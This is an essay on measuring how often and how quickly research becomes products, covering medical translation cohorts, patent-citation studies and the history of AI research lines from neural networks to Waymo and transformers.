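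The glass on many mobile phones supports his case. According to the National Research Council, a chemist at Corning accidentally overheated a sheet of glass in 1953 and found that it bounced when it fell. The company began a programme on strengthened glass and introduced Chemcor in 1961, but the product never found a steady market, and Corning shelved the work in 1971. In 2007 Apple needed thin, tough glass for the iPhone and gave Corning six weeks to supply it. Corning adapted the old material into Gorilla Glass, which has since gone into more than 750 products. Someone starting from nothing would have had little chance of meeting Apple's deadline.

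Corning had invented Chemcor and already knew its properties. But it had no customer for the material for 36 years, and it couldn't have learned from its laboratory records that Chemcor would be used in telephones. A company that follows Buxton's advice will still find far more old ideas than it can develop, and the advice doesn't help it choose among them.

### Why backward tracing cannot give a conversion rate

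To choose, the company would want to know how often ideas like these succeed. Tracing can't tell it, however carefully historians do the work.

The 1995 and 2003 diagrams together covered 19 industries. Suppose each industry rested on five separate research lines, for a total of 95 successful lines. The diagrams would look the same whether researchers had started 200 lines in all, for a conversion rate of almost half, or 10,000, for a rate of just under 1%.

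According to Project Hindsight's figures, the Defense Department spent about $10 billion on research in science and technology between 1945 and 1963, and the median technology event that it funded cost about $45,000. Multiplying that median by 710 events gives roughly $32 million, or 0.3% of the spending, but this doesn't show that the other 99.7% was wasted.

That conclusion would be badly wrong. The $10 billion paid for research relevant to all the department's weapons, but the teams studied only 20 systems. They estimated that a more exhaustive search of those same systems would have found two or three times as many events. The median also ignores how much the most expensive events cost. To calculate a real conversion rate, the Hindsight teams would have needed the outcome of every research project the money paid for, but they had only a list of successes and a budget.

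They knew they had no comparison group of failures, and explained that failure is very hard to define. Their example was the Navaho missile, which never entered service and so would be a failure if one counted only finished weapons. But its development produced guidance and propulsion technology that engineers used widely in other systems. Whether Navaho failed therefore depends on whether one is judging the missile or the research done for it.

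Whoever compiles the record can deal with this difficulty as with the choice of dates, by settling the definition beforehand. To learn how often research leads to a product, they have to list the projects before knowing how they turned out, because tracing more successes would not show how many projects failed.

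## Following research forward to patents, trials and products

Contopoulos-Ioannidis, Ntzani and Ioannidis made such a list for laboratory science in *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications* (2003), the study mentioned earlier. Only five of the 101 medical promises on their list had led to a licensed treatment by October 2002.

Counting patents gives a much more encouraging result. *The Dual Frontier* (Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones, 2017) found that 80% of scientific papers with at least one citation connect to a later patent. Someone arguing about speculative research could quote either figure, so it matters what each one measures.

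### What became of 101 medical promises

The papers came from six leading journals, including *Science*, *Nature* and *Cell*. *How to distort 0.004% of the statistics*, by the biologist Lovell-Badge (2013), describes how the researchers chose them. They screened 25,190 articles for words such as "therapy", "prevention" and "vaccine", which left 562. From these they kept the 101 whose abstracts made a clear clinical promise and whose technology was still experimental.

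They then looked for randomised trials, in which chance decides which patients get the new treatment. By October 2002, 27 of the 101 technologies had a published randomised trial, and 19 had a trial with a favourable result. Five had a licence, but doctors used only one of those extensively, a class of drugs for high blood pressure called ACE inhibitors.

Most of the technologies that dropped out did so before trials. Someone who counted only the 27 that reached trials would have found that 19% were licensed, but would have missed the other 74.

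Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues also found that a technology with no published human study after 10 to 12 years was unlikely to get one later. A funder of medical research could use that as a rough cutoff, but people arguing about neural networks in the 1980s had no comparable figure.

The rate is based on only five successes, so chance alone gives it a margin of error from roughly 2% to 11%. That range doesn't account for any bias in how the researchers chose the papers.

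One of Lovell-Badge's doubts is that the researchers stopped looking in 2002. Eflornithine, a drug in one of the papers, has since been licensed for sleeping sickness, and regulators have approved two rotavirus vaccines based on research in another. Lovell-Badge therefore counts seven licensed technologies, or 7%. There could be more, but outsiders can't check because the researchers gave no details of the 74 technologies without a trial. Lovell-Badge was writing for Understanding Animal Research, a group that defends animal experiments, but readers can check the drug licences in public records.

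The search also missed useful work. William Crowley, who wrote a commentary on the 2003 paper, pointed to articles in the same journals on cloning growth hormone and cytokines (proteins that immune cells use as signals), which led to successful treatments. The search would also have missed Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA, which didn't mention any medical use. So the 5% applies only to explicit promises and doesn't show how often basic research turns out to be useful.

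Crowley then divided the one widely used class of drugs by all 25,000 or so articles and got 0.004%, a mistake that spread further than the original result. Nobody had followed the 25,089 articles that the researchers screened out, so they don't belong in the denominator. Campaigners turned the figure into a claim that only 0.004% of animal experiments directly benefit human health.

### Did industry authors speed things up?

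Technologies reached clinical experiments about eight times as fast when one of the paper's authors worked in industry (95% confidence interval: 3 to 19). A research director might conclude that academics should find a company partner as early as possible.

The figure doesn't justify that advice. Companies presumably joined the projects that already looked closest to a usable drug, and those would have moved faster anyway. A company with an author on the paper may also have owned the compound, which would have given it the right to run a trial and a reason to pay for one.

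Ioannidis, in *Materializing research promises* (2004), suggests that companies mostly develop research they were involved in from the start, and seldom pick up work academics have done independently. That could be because taking part commits a company to a project, or because companies take part only in projects they already want to develop. The 101 papers can't show which explanation is right. A better test would compare similar projects that narrowly won or narrowly lost a competition for an industry partner.

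### Later medical cohorts

*How often do highly promising cancer biology discoveries translate into effective treatments?* (Waters and Prasad, 2021) followed 88 papers from 1999 to 2009 that were about experimental cancer treatments or prevention and used words such as "breakthrough" or "highly promising". By June 2020, 17 of them (19%) had led to a treatment that doctors had adopted.

This is almost four times the earlier rate, but many of the treatments were much further along at the start. Waters and Prasad included some that were already in non-randomised human trials, and they accepted reviews and commentaries. Five of the 17 successes came within a year of the paper, so calling those treatments breakthroughs was hardly a forecast. Without those five, the rate falls to 12 of 83 papers, or 14%, and the mean time to adoption rises from 4.9 years to 6.8.

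The 88 papers also contain only 70 distinct claims. Three of the successful papers were about vaccines made from a patient's own immune cells, and all three count as successes because of the same prostate cancer drug. Counting each claim once gives 12 successes out of 70, or 17%. Counting claims instead of papers makes little difference here, but it could make a large difference in a field where hundreds of people write about the same idea.

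In this group too, papers with industry funding led to an adopted treatment more often, in five of 11 cases against six of 59 without such funding. But the five funded successes took longer, an average of 8.4 years against 4.9 for the other six, calculated from the dates that Waters and Prasad list. With so few cases the difference may well be chance, but it is a reason not to assume that the eightfold speed-up holds generally.

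*Analysis of animal-to-human translation* (Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues, 2024) combined 122 reviews covering 367 treatments tested on animals. Of the 281 treatments first tested on animals more than ten years earlier, half had reached a human study, 40% a randomised trial and 5% regulatory approval. Among those approved, the median time to approval was ten years.

The two 5% figures agree partly by luck. Treatments for circulatory diseases, including stroke, make up 166 of the 281, and only 1% of them won approval, compared with about 10% of the rest. Ineichen and colleagues also warn that they found their treatments through reviews of how well animal results carry over to people, and that scientists may write such reviews more often in fields that have had some success. For 49 treatments, the first animal experiment came after the first human trial, so research on a treatment doesn't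 always start with animals.

The definition of approval can matter even more than the choice of cases. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* covers acute-injury treatments that scientists had tested on small rodents. Of 83 drugs that went on to human trials and had clear outcomes, three were full successes, meaning new drugs approved for the injury in question. Another four succeeded with caveats, and 29 were approved for some other condition. The success rate is 4% counting only full successes, or 43% counting any approval. Drugs that work can still miss approval for reasons such as weak commercial prospects, lack of funding and manufacturing trouble, according to *The 5% Problem*.

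All these researchers started from published results, so they missed work that was never published. *Animal to human translation* describes how Lindl and colleagues started earlier, with 51 applications for permission to experiment on animals, which scientists had to write before they had any results. They found very little benefit to patients within ten years, though ten years may be too short. Hackam and colleagues followed highly cited animal studies, about a third of which reached randomised trials. But papers are cited partly because their results hold up, so this sample favours success.

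### Asking companies which research they needed

In *Academic research and industrial innovation*, the economist Mansfield (1991) started from products, as the historians of the mouse and the missile did, but he included unremarkable ones. He took a random sample of 76 large American firms in seven industries and asked their research executives what share of all the new products introduced between 1975 and 1985 the firms could not have developed without a delay of at least a year if recent academic research hadn't existed.

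The average answer was 11% of new products and 9% of new manufacturing processes. The share of products was 27% for drugs, 11% for information processing and 1% for oil. Executives said academic research had given "very substantial aid" to another 8% of products. The average lag from the academic finding to the first sale was seven years, both overall and in information processing.

These answers rest on executives' judgement of what would have happened without the academic work. The firms believed their products would have arrived at least nine years later on average. The executives knew their products well, but nobody can check a guess like that. Mansfield thought it uncertain enough that he assumed eight years in his own calculations.

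Mansfield's 11% is the share of products that needed research, and it is easy to mistake for the share of research that led to products. That conversion rate could be far higher or lower. We can't calculate it from his survey because, like the tire tracks diagrams, it has no count of the projects that led nowhere.

A more serious problem with the seven-year lag is that Mansfield defined "recent" research as work from the 15 years before the product's introduction, so no lag in the survey could be longer than 15 years. Suppose the true lags were spread evenly between zero and 40 years. Their mean would be 20 years, but a survey with a 15-year limit would include only the shortest ones, and their mean would be 7.5. It would also be 7.5 if the true lags were spread evenly between zero and 100 years. The limit by itself would therefore produce a mean of about seven years, so Mansfield's figure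 is weak evidence about how long research takes to become a product.

Mansfield openly left out very old research, arguing that its benefits are hard to measure and worth little to a present-day investor. At an interest rate of 20%, a dollar that arrives in 20 years is worth about three cents now. His main aim was to estimate what society earns from academic research, which he put at 28% a year. Leaving out old research was cautious for that purpose because it left out benefits, but it isn't cautious for estimating the lag. The Congressional Budget Office's review of Mansfield's method also discusses how sensitive the 28% is to definitions.

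Some evidence suggests that the limit shortened the measured lag less than it could have. Mansfield cites an earlier study by Gellman of innovations from 1953 to 1973, which had no such limit and still found an average lag of 7.2 years for those based on academic research. But Gellman counted only inventions conceived by someone at a university, while Mansfield also counted products that needed a university's theory or instruments, which may have longer lags. Mansfield also measured the lag from the last academic finding a product needed, which shortens it further.

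In *Academic research and industrial innovation* (1998), Mansfield repeated the survey with 77 firms for 1986 to 1994 and kept the 15-year definition. According to AcaWiki's summary of the paper, the share was again above 10% and the lag had become shorter.

### Counting the steps from a paper to a patent

Ahmadpoor and Jones used a computer to trace references between 4.8 million American patents from 1976 to 2015 and 32 million papers from 1945 to 2013, rather than asking people for their opinions. Kellogg Insight's *The Surprisingly Short Journey from Ivory Tower to Patent Office* (2017) explains how they measured the distance between papers and patents.

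A paper that a patent cites is at distance 1. A paper that no patent cites, but that a paper at distance 1 cites, is at distance 2, and so on. For example, a patent on a speech recogniser might cite a paper on training methods, which cites a paper on statistics, which cites a theorem. The training paper is at distance 1, the statistics paper at 2 and the theorem at 3, unless there is a shorter route from another patent. A patent that cites a paper is also at distance 1, and a patent that cites only that patent is at distance 2.

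By this measure, 80% of papers cited at least once connect to a later patent, and 61% of patents connect back to a paper. Patents in artificial intelligence are among the closest to research, while patents on locks and envelopes are among the furthest from it. The average delay for a direct citation was 6.66 years, and indirect links usually took less than 20 years.

This approach has an advantage over a diagram of successful industries because the 32 million papers include forgotten ones. It also shows who passes knowledge to whom. Universities and non-profit institutions produced nearly 80% of the papers that patents cite directly, and companies own most of the patents citing them.

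But a large share of science can be within a few citations of a patent even if patents rarely cite any particular paper. Suppose each paper has a 3% chance of being cited directly by a patent, and ten later papers cite each paper. The chance that a patent cites the original paper or one of those ten is then 28%. Including the hundred papers that cite those ten raises the chance to about 97%. These figures assume the papers are independent, which real ones aren't, so the true chances would be lower.

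Each link is also weaker evidence than it looks. Researchers cite papers to give background, to be polite or to disagree. Patents cite earlier work mainly to establish legally what is new in the invention, so a citation doesn't show that the inventor used or even read the paper. A company may never make what it patents. The 80% figure also excludes uncited papers. If a third of all papers were uncited, the share of all papers would be about 53%.

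Direct citations are a stricter test. The European Research Council, which funds academic research in Europe, followed 6,671 of its projects from 2007 to 2016. By early 2023, patent applications had cited 40% of them, according to Science|Business' *Basic research takes an average of 3.7 years to be cited* (2023). This is a proper forward cohort, since it includes projects that were never cited. The average delay before citation was 3.7 years, which is probably too low because the newest projects had had only about six years to be cited.

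### How 5% and 80% can both be true

A medical promise counts as kept only when the promised treatment is licensed. A link to a patent is a weaker test, because it requires only a chain of references connecting the research to any invention, and each reference may be trivial.

A paper can easily lead to a patent without leading to a treatment. For example, a 1981 paper might report that a protein shrinks tumours in mice. A company might then patent a way of making the protein, citing the paper, but find in a trial that the protein doesn't help patients. The paper would count among both the 80% that connect to a patent and the 95% of promises without a licensed treatment.

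| Starting group | End point | Share that reached it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 papers with a medical promise | Licensed treatment by 2002 | 5% | Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues |
| 70 claims about promising cancer treatments | Adoption by doctors by 2020 | 17% | Waters and Prasad |
| 281 treatments first tested on animals over ten years earlier | Regulatory approval | 5% | Ineichen and colleagues |
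| Papers with at least one citation | Any chain of citations to a patent | 80% | Kellogg Insight |

The 80% figure is good evidence against the belief that most academic science has no connection to industry. It barely helps a funder judge whether a particular research line will become a product, because a line that fails completely can still be a few citations away from a patent. The 5% figure is more relevant to that funder, but it comes from a field where every product needs regulatory approval.

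### What researchers have measured for AI

*Measuring how computer science research translates into innovation and development* (Cinus, Septiandri and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a forward cohort for AI. The researchers collected 200,000 papers published between 1980 and 2022 in AI and five related areas, including computer vision and language processing. Many came from leading conferences such as NeurIPS and ICML. The researchers looked for links from each paper to patents and to online repositories where programmers share code.

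They report that 4% of AI papers "became patents" and 18% "went into repositories". "Became patents" overstates the evidence, which is that a patent cited the paper. Across all six areas, the figures were 7.1% and 11.6%. AI papers therefore did worse than average on patents and better on code, which may reflect AI researchers' habit of sharing code as much as the usefulness of their work.

The raw 4% is probably too low as a long-run rate because it combines papers from 1980 with papers from 2022, which had had almost no time to be cited in a patent. Cinus and colleagues corrected for this with survival analysis, a statistical method that accounts for events that have not happened yet, and found a typical lag of 10 to 15 years for patents. The lag for repositories was about five years in computer vision and language processing. The patent lag is much longer than Ahmadpoor and Jones's 6.66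 years, partly because an average over existing citations leaves out papers that patents have not yet cited.

They found that papers combining existing knowledge in conventional ways were more likely to lead to patents, while unconventional papers were more likely to end up in code repositories. A funder who judged speculative research by a single end point would therefore conclude that unusual ideas do badly if they counted patents, and well if they counted code.

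Neither a repository nor a patent is a product. A repository may hold a student's homework, and a patented method may have no buyers. *A Global Dataset Mapping the AI Innovation from Academic Research* (2025) also links AI papers to industrial patents, using the language model BERT. It could save later researchers a lot of work, but it too stops at the patent. Nobody seems to have taken a fixed set of AI papers and counted how many led to something that customers use.

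### Designing a forward cohort for AI

To do this, a researcher could draw a random sample of all the papers accepted at a few AI conferences in, say, 1990, 2000 and 2010. A keyword search like the medical one would work badly, because AI authors promise applications in very different terms, and some of the most useful papers may contain no such promise. The researcher could instead record which sampled papers include a practical promise and compare them with the rest. Grant applications would be an even better starting point, if funders released them, because they include projects that produced nothing worth publishing.

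The next step is to group the papers into research lines. Otherwise, a popular idea with 40 papers in the sample would count as 40 successes or 40 failures. Two people should do the grouping separately, following a written rule and using only papers published up to the starting year. They will still know that neural networks eventually worked, but these limits help them avoid defining a line by what later succeeded.

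The compiler should then record several end points for every line, with a date for each:

| End point | Where to look | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Other people use the code | Repositories and download counts | Coursework and commercial use look alike |
| A patent cites the work directly | Patent databases | The owner may never use the patent |
| A company sells a product that depends on the method | Technical documentation, interviews with engineers | Companies keep many of their methods secret |
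| Ten outside organisations pay for such a product | Customer lists, company reports | Leaves out methods that a company uses only internally |

The third and fourth rows matter most and would take the most work. The compiler needs a rule for when a product "depends" on a method. One possible rule is that the product's engineers say they would have needed a substitute if the method hadn't existed. This is close to Mansfield's question and has the same weakness, but it is much stricter than requiring a citation.

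A sample of 100 research lines would be too small. With a true conversion rate of 5%, the sample would yield about five products, and the margin of error would be as wide as in the medical cohort. With 400 lines and 20 products, the estimated range would narrow to roughly 3% to 8%.

AI research lines don't succeed independently of each other. Once neural networks began to work well after 2012, many ideas that depended on them became useful within a few years. If each cohort is followed for 15 years, one starting in 2010 would include this period and show a high success rate, while one starting in 1990 would miss it and show a low one. The sample therefore needs several widely spaced starting years, with a separate result for each, because an average across them wouldn't describe any particular period.

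The compiler should also publish the full list of lines of research, including the apparent failures, so that other people can correct it. Lovell-Badge could update the medical count for eflornithine but couldn't correct anything about the 74 technologies that the researchers hadn't described.

Secrecy would remain the hardest problem. If a search of public documents finds no product, the line of research may have failed, or a company may be using the method secretly. The compiler could estimate how often secret use occurs by choosing 50 lines at random and asking engineers at several large companies about them in confidence. If the public search had found three products among those 50 lines and the engineers knew of six, the true conversion rate for the whole cohort would probably be about twice the measured rate.

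## How long AI research took to reach products

Until someone builds a forward cohort for AI, the best substitute is a list of well-known research lines that includes the failures. Such a list shows how long the successful lines took and what happened to them afterwards. It can't show what share of all research lines become products, because it includes only well-known ones.

The dates for most of the older successes come from the National Academies' 2020 appendix, and those for the newer techniques come from original papers and launch announcements. In the table, "first product" means the earliest version released as a product, and "mass use" means that at least a million people regularly used a product containing the technique, whether or not they knew it was there.

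| Research line | First demonstration | First product | Mass use | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural networks, which learn by adjusting the connections between simple units | 1958 | 1990, detecting card fraud | 2012, speech recognition on Android phones | The basis of the leading AI systems |
| Hidden Markov models, which infer the likeliest words behind a series of sounds | 1970s (mathematics: 1966) | 1987 or 1990, dictation | 2011, Siri | Neural networks have mostly replaced them |
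| Lisp machines, computers designed to run the AI language LISP | Mid-1970s | 1980–81 | Never | Nobody makes them |
| Expert systems, which apply a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules | 1978, for R1 | 1980, checking computer orders | Never, as a separate product | Similar rules survive in business software |
| Fifth Generation, Japan's project for computers that reason by logic | 1980s | None that sold widely | Never | Ended in the 1990s |
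| Cyc, a store of common-sense knowledge that people enter by hand | Began in 1984 | 1990s, contract work | Never | Main aim unmet |
| Self-driving cars, which steer using cameras and other sensors | 1980s | 2020, driverless taxis | Unclear | Over half a million trips a week |
| Convolutional networks, which look for the same small patterns all over an image | 1989 | 1996, reading cheques | 2013, Google photo search | Common in image analysis |
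| Bayesian spam filters, which judge a message by how often its words occur in spam | Mid-1990s | Late 1990s | 2000s | In use alongside newer methods |
| IBM Watson in medicine, which searched medical text to suggest treatments | 2011, on a quiz show | 2013 | Never | IBM sold the business in 2022 |
| Diffusion models, which make images by removing noise step by step | 2015 | 2022 | 2022 | Common in image and video generators |
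| Transformers, which weigh how much each word in a passage bears on the others | 2017 | 2019, Google search | 2019 in search, 2022 in chatbots | The basis of leading language models |
| Learning from human preferences, which trains a system on people's choices between two outputs | 2017 | 2022 | 2022 | A routine part of chatbot training |
| Mechanistic interpretability, which studies how a network computes its answers | 2020 | Monitors inside Anthropic by 2026 | No | Original aim unresolved |

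### Neural networks had customers long before the boom

Neural networks reached customers as a fraud detector 32 years after the first one was built, but only five years after the method behind that product was developed. The first, the perceptron, which Frank Rosenblatt developed at Cornell in 1958, had a single layer of adjustable connections and could learn only simple distinctions. HNC Software's fraud detector used several layers. Training such networks by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the connections to reduce the error, dates to 1985, according to the National Academies. HNC started in 1986 and had its product by 1990. The 32-year gap is therefore weaker support than it seems for the reply that neural networks, too, had nothing to sell for decades.

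Even 32 years may be too long an estimate. In 1960 Bernard Widrow and Ted Hoff at Stanford published the learning rule for ADALINE, a close relative of the perceptron, and engineers later used the rule to cancel echoes on telephone lines. Most people who say neural networks went decades without practical results leave this out, perhaps because an echo canceller does not look like artificial intelligence.

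Yann LeCun's group at Bell Labs trained a convolutional network to recognise images in 1989. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*, the long paper by LeCun and colleagues on their cheque reader, reports that American banks had been using the system since June 1996, so the lag was seven years. The National Academies date its use on cheques to 1998, the year the paper was published, which would make the lag nine years. The US Postal Service adopted a reader for handwritten addresses in 1997, based on research that began at the University at Buffalo in 1992.

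Most computer vision researchers preferred other methods to neural networks until 2012. But by 2005, banks, card companies and the post office were already relying on neural networks. The technology lacked prestige and a large market for most of those years, but a funder who looked for paying customers would have found some. Neural networks are therefore a weak precedent for a laboratory with nothing on sale.

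### Dictation and spam filters

Counting from a single early date can greatly exaggerate how long research took to reach products, as it does for hidden Markov models. The mathematics dates from 1966 and describes a chain of hidden states that can be observed only through the signals they produce. In speech, the hidden states are roughly the sounds a person means to make, and the signals are what the microphone records. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon and IBM did not apply the idea to speech until the 1970s. Kurzweil had a commercial speech product in 1987, and Dragon Systems, whose founder had worked at both places, followed in 1990.

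Dragon's first product came 24 years after 1966 and about 15 years after the speech research. Even then, it cost thousands of dollars, and users had to pause between words.

In 2011 Apple put Siri, a spin-off from the research institute SRI, on the iPhone. Hidden Markov models had taken 45 years to get from mathematics to Siri, but in 2014 Apple moved Siri's speech recognition to neural networks, which have since taken over most of the field. Hidden Markov models would count as a complete success in any record that stops at mass use. Such a record would leave out how soon they were replaced, which would probably matter to a company that had built its future on them.

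Spam filters took much less time. Academic and industrial researchers worked on classifying text by probability in the mid-1990s, and companies were selling filters based on it by the end of the decade. Hardly anyone cites this case, presumably because it went smoothly. Customers already had a problem with spam, a mistake did little harm, and the user could correct it with a click.

### Self-driving cars since 2020

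Driverless cars took more than 30 years to go from research to a first product. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon and in Munich had shown by the late 1980s that a computer could drive a car. In a 2020 appendix, the National Academies still saw "many technical and nontechnical barriers to widespread deployment". That October, Waymo, Google's sister company, let the public in Phoenix hail cars with nobody at the wheel.

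Waymo's robotaxi service then took several more years to grow. It provided 250,000 paid rides a week in April 2025 and 500,000 less than a year later, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reports that the service covered 14 cities by September 2026.

Waymo's cars still have trouble with roadworks. California barred them from its freeways from 11 November 2026, after three drove into a construction closure near Burlingame and another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused freeway rides everywhere, for the second time that year (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*). It was still providing more than half a million passenger trips a week on ordinary streets. Its co-chief executive had outlined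 how it could reach a million a week in 2026 (Claims Journal, 2026, *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026*).

Self-driving cars are clearly a product, but it is harder to say whether they are a good business. Waymo completed a record 1.53 million driverless rides in California in September, according to state data in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). But 47.9% of the miles its cars drove there in the third quarter had no rider aboard, up from 41.1% in the second. Staff helped the cars remotely about four times for every 100 rides. Some of the empty driving may be preparation for new areas, in which case it will fall. If it doesn't fall, Waymo will be paying to drive almost two miles for every mile it can charge for.

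Investors appear willing to wait for a profit. Alphabet, Waymo's parent company, put $13 billion into Waymo's latest funding round, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Claims Journal. If the end point were lasting profit, this row would still be blank almost four decades after the first demonstrations.

Some of the research reached less ambitious products sooner. The National Academies list pedestrian detection and automated parking among carmakers' uses of computer vision. A funder in 1990 would have waited 30 years for driverless cars, but much less time for safer ordinary cars.

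### The techniques behind the 2022 boom

Ashish Vaswani and colleagues at Google introduced the transformer in June 2017, in *Attention Is All You Need*. Earlier language networks read a sentence one word at a time. A transformer compares all the words with one another at once, which suits chips that do many calculations in parallel. The researchers tested it on translation from English into German and French, and it beat the best previous systems in both. Training the larger model took three and a half days on eight graphics chips.

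"Attention Is All You Need" introduced the transformer in June 2017. In October 2019, 28 months later, Google began using BERT, a language model built from transformers, to interpret about one in ten English-language searches in the United States. Millions of people had therefore used transformers for three years without knowing it before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, when most people think the technique arrived.

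Google could move quickly because it employed the inventors and already owned the search engine. It didn't have to find customers or teach them a new habit. A startup with an equally good method would have had to do both, so 28 months is probably close to the best case. That figure also excludes earlier work on attention, the mechanism that does the comparing, which Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio had applied to translation in 2014.

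Learning from human preferences also dates from June 2017. Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind wanted to train systems to do things that are easy to recognise but hard to specify. They showed people pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot or a computer game and asked which was better. One model learned to predict the choices, and its predictions served as the reward for a second model, which learned by trial and error. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour to make.

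In January 2022 OpenAI made its InstructGPT models, which it had trained to follow instructions, the default for paying developers. The accompanying paper described the full method, which uses predicted rewards. But according to OpenAI's later list of its models, the versions on sale at that point were trained more simply, to imitate answers that people had written or given the top rating. The first model on the list to use the full method, text-davinci-003, came out in November 2022, two days before the chatbot ChatGPT. The lag is therefore about four and a half years if the January models count, or nearly five and a half if only the full method does.

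The change of market matters more than the missing year. In 2017, someone forecasting the commercial value of this research would have looked at robots and games, because the paper covered them. They could have been right that the method worked but wrong about which industry would use it.

Diffusion models were slower. In 2015 Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues described how to add noise to an image in many small steps until only noise is left, and train a network to undo each step. The trained network can then turn pure noise into a new image. The early results were unimpressive, and for several years a rival technique made better pictures. Jonathan Ho, Ajay Jain and Pieter Abbeel greatly improved the method in 2020.

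OpenAI began charging for images from DALL-E 2, its diffusion-based generator, in July 2022. By the end of September, DALL-E 2 had more than 1.5 million active users. The original diffusion idea took seven years to reach a product, and the improved version took two. Going from first sale to mass use then took about two months, compared with 22 years for neural networks.

Much of that difference comes from how companies now deliver software. A bank in 1990 had to buy and install a fraud detector, while anyone with a web browser could try DALL-E 2. People could also enjoy the 2022 products within a minute. Even an excellent new technique for controlling chemical plants would have reached far fewer people in its first two months.

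### Expert systems were quick to sell and expensive to keep

Expert systems had the shortest route to a product of any of the older techniques. In the late 1970s the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) sold its VAX computers as sets of parts that varied by order, and orders often arrived with parts missing or incompatible. John McDermott at Carnegie Mellon wrote R1 in 1978 to check the orders. It stored engineers' knowledge as rules such as "if the order includes this part, add that cable". DEC was using R1 by 1980 and later estimated that it saved tens of millions of dollars a year.

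R1 was quick partly because it had a customer from the start. DEC already knew what the problem cost and had failed to solve it with conventional programs. The task was narrow, and a technician could tell whether the answer was right. McDermott also had an existing method to build on. Stanford researchers had begun work on DENDRAL, usually considered the first expert system, in 1965, and the lag is 15 years if counted from then.

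MYCIN, another Stanford system, recommended antibiotics for serious infections, but no hospital adopted it for routine use. A consultation meant typing answers to a long series of questions, and it was unclear who would be responsible for a mistake. Still, judged by its test results alone, MYCIN looked at least as ready for the market as R1. In a blind comparison that its developers published in 1979, outside specialists found 65% of its recommendations acceptable, a higher score than any of the five Stanford infectious disease specialists received.

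R1's success helped create an industry. IntelliCorp, a Stanford spin-off from 1980, developed a tool for building expert systems on Lisp machines, computers with hardware that could run Lisp efficiently, which was difficult on ordinary machines at the time. MIT had built more than 30 Lisp machines by 1979 and other laboratories wanted their own, so two companies, Lisp Machines Inc. and Symbolics, spun off to make them. Programmers were supposed to be far more productive on a machine designed around their language, and many who used one thought they were.

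Manufacturers had made perhaps 7,000 LISP machines by 1988. By then, general-purpose workstations could run LISP well enough for less money. Some used RISC processors, which had gone from research at Stanford and Berkeley into products within a few years and contributed to the decline of LISP machines. Lisp Machines Inc. went bankrupt in 1987, and Symbolics lasted until 1996. Lucid, which sold LISP software for other firms' workstations, tried to move into tools for a more popular language and went bankrupt in 1994. The Symbolics operating system still has enough admirers that a new version came out in July 2026.

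Besides the hardware problems, expert systems were hard to maintain. Elliot Soloway, Judy Bachant and Keith Jensen reported in 1987 that R1, which DEC had renamed XCON, had grown to 6,200 rules and that about half of them changed every year. Each new DEC product needed new rules, which could interact with the old ones in unforeseen ways. A company that bought an expert system therefore had to keep rewriting it. DEC sold enough computers to justify the expense, but many firms with smaller problems could not justify it.

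An investor comparing AI techniques in 1984 would have seen that expert systems had gone from laboratory to factory in two years, while multilayer neural networks had no product. Ranking the two by date of first sale would have put them in the wrong order. The expert system R1 had solved one valuable problem with rules, but the new companies needed the next problem to be cheaper to solve, and R1's success was not evidence that it would be.

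The companies collapsed more than the technique did. Insurers still use if-then rules to assess applications, and tax software uses them to choose forms, though few people call this AI. The research succeeded if we judge it by whether people rely on it, but not if we judge it by lasting profit for the firms that specialised in it.

A quick first application isn't a bad sign either, since transformers reached Google search almost as fast as R1 reached DEC. One difference is that engineers could extend a transformer to a new subject by giving it more text, while extending an expert system like R1 meant interviewing another expert and writing more rules. A funder looking at an early product would learn more from the cost of the second and third applications than from the date of the first.

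### Japan's Fifth Generation project and Cyc

In 1982, Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry started the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year effort to build a new generation of computers that would hold conversations, translate languages and reason from stored knowledge. The project's researchers chose logic programming, in which a programmer states facts and rules and the computer works out what follows from them. They planned machines that used many processors to make at least 100 million such inferences a second. The plan alarmed the British and American governments, which expanded their own computing programmes in response.

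The researchers built five designs of parallel machines that ran logic programs, but Japan's computer companies saw no market for them. In June 1992 Andrew Pollack reported in the *New York Times* that the government had spent more than $400 million and was now offering the software free to anyone, including foreigners. Ordinary processors had improved quickly in the meantime, as they had for Symbolics' customers.

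Computers now do most of what the Fifth Generation project promised. They converse and translate, but they learned to do so from large amounts of text, not from logical rules. The planners correctly predicted what people would want but chose the wrong way to build it. A record organised by goals would list the project as decades early, while one organised by research lines has to list it as a failure. Funders pay for a particular method, so the second record is fairer to them.

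Douglas Lenat started Cyc two years later, in 1984, at a research consortium in Texas. He thought that programs like R1 were brittle because they lacked common sense, such as the fact that a person can't be in two cities at once. He proposed that people type in this knowledge for about a decade, by which time he expected the program to have enough of it to learn the rest mostly by reading.

That point never came. Staff were still adding to Cyc when Lenat died in 2023, and by then it held tens of millions of statements. Cycorp, the company that took over the work in the 1990s, did find customers, including American government agencies and the Cleveland Clinic, which used Cyc to help researchers find patients with particular medical histories. If a product needs only a paying customer, Cyc became one within about a decade. But its customers were paying for help with specific databases, whereas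 Lenat had promised a machine with general common sense.

Cyc was hard to judge because it always seemed to be making progress. The number of statements in it rose every year, and there was no obvious number that should have been enough. Lenat's ten-year target for learning by reading was a much better test, and by the mid-1990s Cyc had fairly clearly missed it.

### IBM Watson in medicine

In February 2011 IBM's Watson beat two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*. It searched a large collection of text for possible answers, scored each one in many different ways and chose the highest. IBM said that Watson would next be used in medicine, where it would process more research than any doctor could read and help choose treatments for cancer. IBM announced the first commercial medical products based on Watson only two years later, in February 2013.

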